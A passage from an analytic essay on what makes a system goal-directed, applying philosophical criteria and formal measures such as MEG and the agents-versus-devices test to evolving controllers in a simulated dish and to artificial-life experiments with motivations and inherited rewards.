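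A thermostat's existence does not depend on the temperature it maintains, so its goal seems to come from its owner. Organisational accounts exclude such cases by requiring a system's goals to come from its need to keep itself in existence. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives one version. It requires an agent to be an individual that produces and maintains itself, to be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and to regulate those interactions by norms based on what it needs to survive.

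A bacterium fits this account well. It builds its own membrane and molecular machinery, and it swims towards places that provide what it needs to maintain them. Chemical concentrations can be better or worse for the bacterium because some of them help it survive.

The account needs both self-maintenance and regulation, because a candle flame arguably maintains itself without regulating the processes involved. Its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning. But when the wax is running out, the flame does nothing to find more or to burn more slowly in order to last.

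The self-maintenance criterion also seems to exclude some clear cases of goal-directed behaviour. A torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its target, and a worker bee may die after stinging an intruder. A defender could say that the torpedo has only its designers' goals and that the bee's colony is the system that maintains itself. The reply about the colony is plausible, but it implies that the goal of a bee's behaviour may come from something larger than the bee.

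The controllers in the dish fall short for a different reason: they do not make or repair anything, although moving towards food prolongs their existence. The continuing population comes closer because copies replace expired members, but the program does the copying. Huffermann (2025), in *Viver é um modo teleologicamente constituído de ser*, argues that an agent need not be a living individual and that other self-organising systems could qualify. Being artificial would therefore not rule the controllers out, but they would need to do much more of their own maintenance.

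### Whether the distinction is a real one

After decades of counterexamples, some writers doubt that goal-directed systems have anything important in common. Okasha notes that the category includes a developing embryo, a migrating bird and an engine, and that knowing how one works helps little in understanding the others. People also tend to see purposes where there are none. Okasha thinks that unless these systems share an internal mechanism, such as a representation of the goal, they may belong together only because they all remind observers of someone trying to do something.

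In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel leaves open whether the distinction always has an objective basis and whether the same system might count as goal-directed from one perspective and not from another. Tugby takes a permissive view in *Teleology*, suggesting that even the Earth's water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed.

In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne are sceptical that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain. They find no empirical evidence that this idea would advance experimental research. The idea is stronger than the claim that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, which their argument doesn't require them to deny. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), DiFrisco describes goal-directedness as a product of natural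 selection and objects to the word "agency" because it brings in human ideas such as intention and deliberation.

One could reply that agency can be real even if mechanisms fully explain it, just as freezing is real although molecular interactions explain it. This answers the claim that a complete mechanical explanation leaves no room for agency, but not the complaint that calling something an agent adds nothing useful. That complaint has some force for Shkolnikov's controllers, because removing inputs and reversing signals shows what they respond to, and calling them agents would not predict anything further about those tests.

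The table applies the criteria to five systems. "Blind constant push" means the controller without the guidance force, and "sensor-using controller" means a controller from World 2 before the signal reversed. For accounts of functions, "yes" means that the behaviour has a function, but not necessarily a goal.

| Criterion | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Homeostat | Blind constant push | Sensor-using controller |
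|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback from the goal (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | No, it is passive | Yes | Yes, once it has a stable setting | No | Yes |
| Feedback with amplification (Powers) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plasticity and recovery, with no further condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nagel's independent variables | No, though Bedau disputes this | Yes | Yes | No, it makes no corrections | Yes |
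| Benefit to something with interests (Bedau) | Only as an organ or instrument | Yes, to its owner | Only to people who use it | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Inner representation of the goal (Okasha) | No | Perhaps, in its setting | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| There because of what it does (Wright) | No | Yes, because someone chose it for this | Yes, for the setting it keeps | Yes | Yes |
| Retained or copied within an interacting population (Garson) | No | Only if selection produced it | No, it is a single machine | Yes | Yes |
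| Produces and regulates itself (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | No | No | No, it regulates but does not produce itself | No | No, it regulates but does not produce itself |

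## Formal tests for goal-directedness

The philosophical criteria leave much to judgement, such as whether a thermostat's setting represents a goal. Some researchers, many of them in machine learning, have tried to replace part of that judgement with calculation. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in taking the "intentional stance" towards a system, treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, when this helps them predict its behaviour. The stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do.

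Shkolnikov does not report any of these calculations for the controllers in the dish, but the definitions are precise enough to predict roughly how each test would turn out.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a record of what a system sensed and did. A device explanation is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer works out how probable each kind of explanation makes the recorded actions, averaging over all the rules or goals under consideration. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

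P(agent | record) = A/(A + D)

where A is the probability of the recorded actions under the agent explanations and D is their probability under the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues applied this test to a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. Under the agent explanation, its goal was one of the four balloons and it made mistakes at an unknown rate. The table gives −ln D for the device explanation and −ln A for the agent explanation, where a lower figure means a better prediction.

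| Movement | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing to another balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

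Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so for the direct route to a balloon, the agent explanation is more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation.

The results depend on which explanations the observer considers. If the agent explanation had to assume the same goal throughout, its score in the fifth case would worsen from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device explanation would score better. Neither explanation works for the random moves. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than both. The method's 92 per cent probability that the random mover is a device therefore means only that the device explanation is slightly less bad than the agent explanation.

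An agent in this sense need not plan. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the current position. Describing that network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

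The blindly pushing controller in Shkolnikov's World 1 is clearly a device. The rule "always push backwards" predicts everything it does, while the goal of being near food would lead an observer to expect steering, which worked better. The sensor-using controllers in World 2 are more like the thermostat, because "push towards the side that the food signal indicates" and "stay near the food" are both short and predict similar behaviour. A long record would probably favour the device explanation, provided the observer considers rules that add up weighted inputs. Once the observer has inferred the controller's twenty numbers, the rule predicts every push, including the bad ones that the goal would not predict.

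A varying population might be classified differently. If the record includes the reversal of the food signal, no fixed steering rule fits both halves, but the goal of being near food fits both except during the recovery. But a rule such as "keep copying the surviving controllers with small changes" would also explain the record, so the observer would have to decide how simple that rule is. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar problem that arises if every possible computer program counts as a device. One such program could work out the best actions for any goal, so describing a system as a device would never be much more complex than describing it as an agent. They suggest reducing this problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

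### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents the goal.

The observer does not have to assume that the system is good at reaching the goal. For each level of success, the method considers the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single decision, this gives each action a probability proportional to

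e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where β represents skill. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. A large positive β makes the best action almost certain, and a large negative β does the same for the worst action. If there are k possible actions, then

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s) + ln k]

where π_β(a | s) is the predicted probability of action a in situation s, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For several decisions, the observer adds up the terms before choosing β.

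Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A prediction of 50 per cent for each direction gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chose at random would score zero.

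Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. The score is zero for a goal that the system's actions cannot affect, and it tends to be lower for easy goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a corner of a grid while wind blew it towards a cliff. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would have done well without aiming for the goal. By the same reasoning, staying near food in the dish would be stronger evidence of goal-directedness if the sustaining region were smaller.

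The mouse's two choices can also represent steering in World 2. A controller that turned towards food 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19. One that always pushed left would score zero if food appeared equally often on both sides, because the goal of reaching food would not help predict its pushes.

In World 1, however, a blind push could score well on MEG, which does not require a system to use its sensors. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always went right would score 0.69 even if it could neither see nor smell. Shkolnikov tried constant pushes in many directions and found that a purely backward push was best at keeping bodies near food. If backward was also the best choice in most of the situations that arose, the goal of being near food would predict the push quite well. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would still favour the device explanation, because "always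 push backwards" predicts the push better than the goal does, whereas MEG compares the goal only with random guessing.

Another peculiarity appears when the food signal is reversed. In the table, a population turns towards food 80 per cent of the time before the reversal. The figures are illustrative, not measurements from the dish.

| Population | Turns towards food | MEG | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
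| Before the reversal | 80% | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| Frozen, after the reversal | 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Varying, halfway through its recovery | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Varying, after its recovery | 80% | 0.19 | +0.19 |

The frozen population gets the same ordinary score for goal-directedness before and after the reversal, because reliably missing the food is as predictable as reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a minus sign to the score when results are worse than random would distinguish the two cases. With the sign, the frozen population counts as avoiding food after the reversal, although its controllers have not changed.

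#### Food or survival

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that bears on whether the controllers pursue food or their own survival. If a system's actions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, and the observer may choose any utility function over either one, the system's MEG is at least as high for the state as for the outcome. In the dish, a push affects how long a controller lasts only through the time its body spends near food. A controller must therefore appear at least as goal-directed towards its body's position as towards its own lifetime, so a high MEG for survival would not show that the controller aimed at survival.

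The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If the observer can choose any utility function, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for its own actions. For example, a controller that always pushes backwards, whatever its inputs, counts as perfectly goal-directed towards pushing backwards. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as positions, and treating a score as evidence from those variables. A low score may only mean that the observer has not considered the system's real goal.

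### Changing what the actions do

Both measures rely on what a system has done, so they can mistake a lucky fit for a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other object could reduce the flow more, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

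In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, on ice. Cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with a probability of 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that wants cheese should choose left after either change, once it has had enough trials to learn about it.

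Kenton and colleagues also cut causal links, because the policy might have changed for some unrelated reason. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the cheese's position. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

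#### The test applied to the dish

Moving the food to the other dot in the dish is much like moving the cheese. Reversing the food signal fits the definition less directly, because it changes what a controller senses rather than what a push does, but it still changes which policy works. Shkolnikov measured occupancy only over the last 20 lifetimes of each run, so the populations had time to adapt.

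The varying populations pass because their steering changed after both interventions. The frozen populations fail only because the experimenter had stopped their policies from changing. They still spent a fair amount of time near the food after it moved, but the test requires the policy to change even if the old one happens to work.

Shkolnikov's control for drift partly substitutes for cutting a causal link. The control populations did not become good at staying near food, which suggests that the other populations acquired their steering because of its effect on lifetime. Repeating the control after the signal reversed would test whether those populations recovered for the same reason.

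On this analysis, being near food is a means to something else for the population, as position is for the mouse. The population's policy follows whatever makes controllers last longer. Applying MEG to behaviour in an unchanged dish could not have shown this, because the controllers that last longer there are also the ones that stay near food.

#### What passing the test establishes

The result applies to the whole population together with the program that copies survivors, since the population's policy changes only through expiry and copying. Kenton and colleagues make a similar distinction for thermostats. A thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by their definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They also classify the reinforcement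 learning process that trains a policy as an agent, but usually not the finished policy.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is a sensible way to describe the dish, but it makes the test easy for a population to pass, because any selection process that still has suitable variants will respond when different behaviour starts to prolong life.

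A population can pass the test for a while even if selection only filters the thermostats already in it. Suppose the fish shop replaces all its heaters with coolers, so that thermostats with one part reversed become the stable ones. If a few of these are left in the shop, they will outlast the others and their share will rise. The shop's overall policy will have adapted to a change in what its thermostats' actions do, although no thermostat has changed and no new ones have appeared. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a population has cumulative selection or anything like a plan.

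A single homeostat passes the test because the same machine found new settings after Ashby reversed one of its connections. A population of controllers also passes, but its adaptation takes place between individuals rather than within one.

The proof that Kenton and colleagues' procedure correctly identifies agents also assumes that agents always find the best policy after a change. The varying populations did not always find it, since their occupancies differed widely from run to run. Without this assumption, the procedure can still detect adaptation, but it is not guaranteed to identify every agent and goal correctly.

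MacDermott and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Whoever applies the test must decide which variables describe ordinary events and which describe the rules behind them, and the test can give different answers for the same causal model depending on that choice. Within one controller's lifetime, its weights are clearly a rule for turning readings into pushes. Over a whole run, however, the population's weights change like any other quantity, while the program that copies and mutates controllers stays the same. The homeostat's switch positions are ambiguous in the same way.

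MEG avoids these labels, but its value can change when the system encounters different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by calculating MEG after interventions. In the dish, this would mean fixing nearness to food as the goal and calculating the signed score before and after each intervention. If the score recovered, that would show that the population still pursued the food. A negative score would show that the population had kept only its old response to the signal.

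### Interpreting a system as having beliefs

Another approach is to look for beliefs and goals that would make sense of the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes work by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo that defines agency in this way. They ask whether an observer can interpret a simple machine's internal state as beliefs about hidden features of a problem that the machine is solving. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) deals with attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, whose behaviour is partly random. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses coinduction, a mathematical technique for reasoning about processes that may never end.

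The controllers in the dish keep no record of earlier readings, so only the current signal could count as a belief about the food. An observer could interpret a signal of +30 as the belief that food is 30 degrees to the right, and the resulting push as what a controller with that belief should do to reach the food.

With signed MEG, the frozen controllers seem to avoid food after the reversal. On the belief-based interpretation, they may still be trying to reach it but be mistaken about where it is. They could also know where the food is and want to get away from it. All three descriptions predict the same pushes, so more observation of the reversed dish cannot decide between them. The controllers' history favours the false belief, because their steering spread when the signal was correctly leading them to food, but that evidence comes from outside their present behaviour.

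A "good regulator" theorem for embodied agents (2025) holds that an observer can ascribe beliefs to any system that regulates successfully. If so, being able to describe a World 2 controller in terms of beliefs adds little to knowing that it keeps the body near food. The description could still be useful if it predicted what the controller would do in new situations, which is Dennett's original standard.

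### Whether the answer depends on the observer

All these tests require the observer to make choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. Building on the account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, they say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments about what counts as meeting it.

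The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with a person holding a stick. The person may use it to feel the way or to hit something, and whether the stick is part of the person or of the surroundings depends on the activity. In the dish, an observer could draw the boundary around one controller, around a controller and its body, or around the whole population with its copying program. The guidance force could be inside or outside that boundary. If it is inside, the system in World 1 responds to the food's position, even though its selected part does not.

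The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem of attributing goals with a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C. An observer could say that its goal is to set the room to 20 °C, but could also say that a rock wants to roll downhill. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, so an observer needs a further principle to pick out meaningful goals.

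Whether the frozen controllers adapt also depends on the definition of adaptation. They push differently when their readings differ, which is enough if any response to an input counts. But the same readings always produce the same push, so the controllers do not adapt if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues are right that a verdict on agency is incomplete until these points are settled, but they go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. A passenger on a moving train is still relative to the seat and moving relative to the ground. Both descriptions are true, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one from the other, but the choice between them matters to a person about to step off. Likewise, anyone asking whether selection gives individual controllers goals has already drawn the boundary around the individual controller, so finding that the population adapts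 does not settle the question.

Physicists have rules for converting measurements between frames, but Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames. That would make the choice much less arbitrary, although it might still depend on what an observer wanted to predict.

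#### The stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with variations on the mouse and its cheese:

- In a grid without cheese, no strategy is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese.
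- A stone that craves cheese can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour.
- If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, moving at random is again as good as any plan.

MEG gives zero in all three cases. The stone has only one possible action, so k is 1 and ln k is zero. With no cheese or with an inescapable black hole, every action has the same expected utility, so assuming the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than random guessing, whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the zero score when there is no cheese, but object that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but a tie at zero means no behaviour provides evidence of the goal. It doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues do not claim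 it does.

The black hole is the most difficult case because, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, the result depends on how the observer models it. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse falls in, the score is zero. If it also depends on the route, a mouse that always goes right can score 0.69, but that score would be for going right, not for reaching the black hole. The two scores are for different goals, so they do not contradict each other.

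Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that goes to cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Experiments can separate some of these possibilities, for example by offering the mouse yellow soap. When Shkolnikov moved the food in the dish, he separated the goal of reaching one particular dot from the goal of reaching whichever dot prolonged life, and the varying populations followed the second. But an observer can always add finer distinctions, so a finite set of experiments will always leave several descriptions of the goal open.

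The calculation is also very difficult for some systems. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the cheese, so each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The number of strategies to consider then grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The robots that evolved to gather at the sun would present this problem, since going there was useful only if other robots went too. The dish is easier to analyse because the bodies do not compete for the same food.

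#### Looking inside the system

Another possible test is to look for a goal inside the system, which might avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals in a way that this kind of probe can find. The result is fairly weak evidence about goals in general, because both tasks involved only sorting artificial data points into two groups, and a different probe might have succeeded.

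The dish illustrates more clearly their point that goals depend partly on the surroundings. An observer who knew all twenty of a controller's numbers, but not whether the food signal was reversed, could not tell whether the controller would steer towards or away from food.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour by simulating systems in realistic surroundings, without first assuming that the systems contain particular goals. They also accept that measures like MEG can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings. A score relative to a stated goal can be informative in this way. Two observers who score controllers on nearness to food, using the same World 2 situations and the same description of possible actions, will get the same results. Those results could distinguish steering from a blind push, even if the observers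 disagree about whether either controller wants anything.

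## Whether the individual controller acquires a goal of its own

After the food signal in Shkolnikov's dish reversed, the varying populations went back to steering towards food, but no controller corrected its own steering. Each kept its original twenty numbers until it expired. If something in the dish pursues food, it might be a single controller during its life, a lineage of controllers linked by copying, or the whole population together with the bodies it moves.

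### Controller, lineage or population

Shkolnikov attributes agency only to the population and the bodies together. By "agency" he means lasting adaptive control in which a behaviour's consequences for the system can determine whether that behaviour continues or changes, without anyone giving the adapting part an objective. The system doesn't have to represent an objective. The population fits this definition because controllers that steer badly expire sooner and others take over their bodies. A single controller doesn't fit it, because steering badly never changes how that controller steers.

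The definition is easy to meet. The fish shop also meets it if a machine replaces ruined thermostats with slightly altered copies of working ones, yet few people would say that the shop wants its tanks to be warm. Shkolnikov reasonably presents this as a narrow use of "agent", but calling the population an agent in this sense does not settle whether anything in the dish has a goal.

Competition among lineages, which requires a population, corrects the steering weight after the reversal, though a single lineage can look purposeful in hindsight. If someone traces the ancestors of a controller alive at the end of World 3 back to the reversal, the steering weight might change sign in a few small steps. But nothing made mutations more likely to go in the helpful direction. Lineages whose weight moved the other way mostly died out, so they have no living members to trace back from. Without rivals,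 a lineage's steering weight would just wander. A lineage also doesn't keep the same body, since each copy takes over the body of an expired controller and not its parent's.

### Having an effect and pursuing it

Selection favoured steering because it kept bodies near food. This explains why steering became common, but not what a controller is doing when it steers. Evolutionary psychologists similarly say that animals execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and the animal does what the trait makes it do even where that no longer helps.

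Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives examples that fit this distinction. Artificial sweeteners trigger taste receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar. An animal that maximised fitness would stop drinking artificially sweetened water once it found that the water contained no energy, but one that executes adaptations may go on drinking it for the taste. Sea slugs eat almost anything, and would eat their newly laid eggs if they did not release a hormone during egg-laying that suppresses eating. Selection presumably kept the hormone because it protects the eggs. The slug need not value its eggs, since egg-laying switches off eating.

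Biologists still find it useful to ask what an organism "should" do to leave more descendants, as if it were an agent with that aim. Okasha's main condition for treating an evolved organism this way is what he calls unity of purpose, which means that its traits must contribute to a single goal and not work against one another. Real organisms don't always meet this condition, because what helps one gene spread can hinder others in the same individual. Spurrett notes that Okasha also denies that selection always tends to maximise fitness, so anyone who assumes it has done so in a particular case needs evidence for that.

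The controllers in the dish easily meet the unity condition, because the program copies all twenty weights together and no weight can spread at the expense of the others. They do less well on the other condition, because in World 1 selection settled on a backward push when better steering was possible. But even a population of perfect controllers would only justify predicting their behaviour as if they wanted to last. The same reasoning applies to the thickness of a shell, which has no aims. For a controller to have a goal of its own, something about the controller itself must treat some results as better than others and change its behaviour accordingly, as selection does for the population.

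### Agents that sense their own hunger

A controller that responds to its own needs as well as to its surroundings is a step towards having a goal of its own. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev simulated agents in a row of 900 cells, where patches of grass appeared at random. An agent could see only its own cell and the two next to it. At each step it rested, moved, jumped, ate or tried to mate. It died if its energy ran out.

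A neural network with 63 weights chose the actions, and offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' weights with small mutations. Besides seven inputs from outside, the network had two "motivation" inputs that depended on the agent's energy, R:

hunger = max{(R₀ − R)/R₀, 0}

readiness to mate = min{R/R₁, 1}

Here R₀ is a comfortable level of energy and R₁ is half of it. An agent at a tenth of R₀ has a hunger of 0.9 and a readiness to mate of 0.2. At R₀ its hunger is zero and its readiness to mate is 1.

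Every agent in the first generation had the same instincts: to eat grass it could see, to try to mate with any neighbour, and to jump away if it had neighbours on both sides. The weights on the motivation inputs started at zero, so hunger did not affect behaviour at first. In a second series of simulations, the researchers suppressed these inputs altogether.

| Chance of grass appearing in a cell at each step | Without motivation inputs | With motivation inputs |
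|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Died out | Survived |
| 1 in 20 | Survived | Survived in larger numbers |

Without the motivation inputs, the agents ended up with three reflexes. They ate grass if they saw it, tried to mate if they saw a neighbour, and rested if they saw neither. With the inputs, they mostly stopped trying to mate when they were hungry and started again when they had energy to spare. This helped because mating used a lot of energy. A portion of grass supplied enough energy for 200 steps of rest, but a single attempt to mate used as much energy as 20 steps of rest, whether or not it succeeded. Ten attempts therefore used up a whole portion, and having a child used five more.

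Burtsev and colleagues' agents spread their weights by surviving and mating, not by earning a score, so selection acted through both survival and reproduction. However, the researchers supplied the formulas for the two motivations, and only the way the agents used them evolved. It is also unclear how much the word "motivation" adds. The researchers describe the result as a new level of control above the reflexes, but the network has a single layer, and the agents that did better also had more information. The comparison shows that agents benefit from knowing how much energy they have. The researchers illustrate it with example runs and don't say how many they made.

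Even so, an agent behaves differently in the same place when it is hungry than when it is well fed, which no controller in the dish can do. But an agent can't change the rule that links its hunger to eating. If the grass became poisonous and drained energy, the agent would grow hungrier with every bite and so keep eating.

### Inherited rewards

An agent that learns could discover that the grass had become harmful if it could tell that things were going badly. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether individuals could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. In their design, an organism inherits a way of rating its situation that is fixed for life, and learns to act in ways that improve the rating.

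Suppose one animal inherits a tendency to find red berries pleasant and another inherits a tendency to find them unpleasant. Both learn equally well, so the first becomes good at finding berries and the second at avoiding them. If the berries are nutritious, the first is more likely to survive and pass on its liking for them. Neither animal needs to know how the berries affect its survival.

Ackley and Littman compared simulated organisms that could both learn and evolve with organisms that could do only one or the other. Populations that could do both survived to the end of the simulation most often. Natural selection acted on the inherited ratings, but the researchers designed the learning method that used them.

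An organism like this receives a delivered reward, because its learning rule uses the rating as a score. An inherited mechanism inside the organism produces the score, and selection shaped that mechanism without scoring it. So selection without delivered reward can produce individuals that generate their own reward.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) went further and let rewards keep changing over the generations. Simulated creatures called Ents moved around a small world, ate plants, reproduced and lived for at most about 200 seconds. They learned by reinforcement, initially with a reward of 0.3 for each unit of food eaten, 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin picked up, and a penalty of 1 for dying before their maximum age.

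Each Ent also inherited an expectation of how much reward it should have collected from each source by a given age. When a mother gave birth, the program compared her rewards with these expectations. If she had earned more than expected from coins, for instance, her offspring inherited a slightly higher reward for coins and a higher expectation, and if she had earned less, they inherited lower values for both. The penalty for early death never changed.

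The coins were useless, and collecting them took time away from eating and reproducing. Bailey gradually increased the supply to see whether the population would stop seeking them. In other tests, a coin acted as a "vitamin", which added energy and made reproduction more likely, or as a "poison", which did the opposite.

| Test | Populations that survived | Reward per coin at the end (0.3 at the start) |
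|---|---|---|
| Learning with fixed rewards | 0 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Changing rewards, slower increase | 8 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Changing rewards, faster increase | 10 of 12 | 0.04 |
| Coins as vitamins | 12 of 12 | 1.0 (the maximum) |
| Coins as weak poison, slower increase | 9 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Coins as strong poison, faster increase | 0 of 12 | Not given |

With fixed rewards, learning only postponed the collapse, because the Ents were learning to collect coins more effectively. When rewards could change, Ents that collected many coins had fewer offspring, so more of the next generation came from mothers who had earned less from coins than expected. In a further test, the reward per coin started at almost nothing, stayed there when the coins were useless, and rose to its maximum when they were vitamins.

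Bailey's design choices, as well as survival, shaped the rewards. Bailey chose the starting rewards by trial and error and designed the rule that adjusts them. After each birth, that rule pushes rewards in a particular direction instead of relying on chance mutation. Bailey writes that nothing explicitly encouraged the Ents to survive, which is hard to reconcile with the penalty for early death. However, the populations with fixed rewards had the same penalty and all died out, so the penalty can't explain the difference between them and the populations with adjustable rewards.

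The Ents are also less individual than they sound, because they all share one learned policy. Bailey's list of what an Ent can observe does not include its own rewards, so an Ent with a high reward for coins and one with a low reward would behave in much the same way in the same situation. The rewards of the whole population change the shared policy, in a process Bailey compares to a majority vote, so if the Ents came to want fewer coins, they did so as a group.

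Bailey argues that even the updated rewards do not reveal the Ents' true goals. The reward for eating might rise to its maximum because eating a great deal starves out another species that competes for space. In that case, Bailey says, the real goal would be to reduce competition. The example seems to confuse what the Ents pursue with why selection favoured the reward, which the saccharin case separates. The Ents would be pursuing food, even if selection favoured the reward because it reduced competition.

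### When an inner evaluation is worth its cost

If a few reflexes are enough to survive, as they were for Burtsev's agents when grass was plentiful, it isn't obvious why selection would produce anything more elaborate. Spurrett tries to explain when selection would favour preferences, which he defines as internal states that represent how valuable an action or situation is likely to be. These states need not be conscious, and an animal can have them without representing a goal or being able to learn.

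He starts from the difficulty of choosing well. An animal's actions use energy, water and time, can expose it to danger, and bring benefits as different as food, rest and mates. Whether it should drink at a waterhole with a lion nearby depends on how thirsty it is and what else it could be doing. An animal that assigns values to the available actions, and updates them as its needs change, can compare drinking with eating or escaping. These values can't just measure calories, because the animal sometimes lacks water or time instead.

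A sensor triggers a car's airbag directly, and since the airbag has only one use, there are no options to weigh. Spurrett accepts that such direct links can also control whole animals, particularly if some behaviours override others, as egg-laying overrides eating in the sea slug. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks a fixed order of drives is enough for most animals, because signals from inside the body are usually reliable. Other organisms can benefit from deceiving an animal about its surroundings, while false signals from its own organs would mostly benefit neither the organs nor the animal.

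Spurrett has two replies. The first is that internal signals can be hard to interpret even when nothing is trying to deceive the animal. The response of salt receptors, for example, depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. The second is that ranking needs in a fixed order makes an animal miss opportunities. If thirst always comes before hunger, a slightly thirsty animal will pass up a rich meal for water it hardly needs. The second reply is stronger because it applies even if every signal is accurate.

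He concludes that preferences should evolve when the same muscles have several competing uses, simple cues don't reliably indicate the best action, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of the extra machinery, and selection can produce that machinery from the existing design. He claims only that preferences are one good solution, and he cites evidence that some animals have them. Before a monkey moved its eyes to one of two targets, activity in the nerve cells that control the movement varied with how much reward each target was likely to bring.

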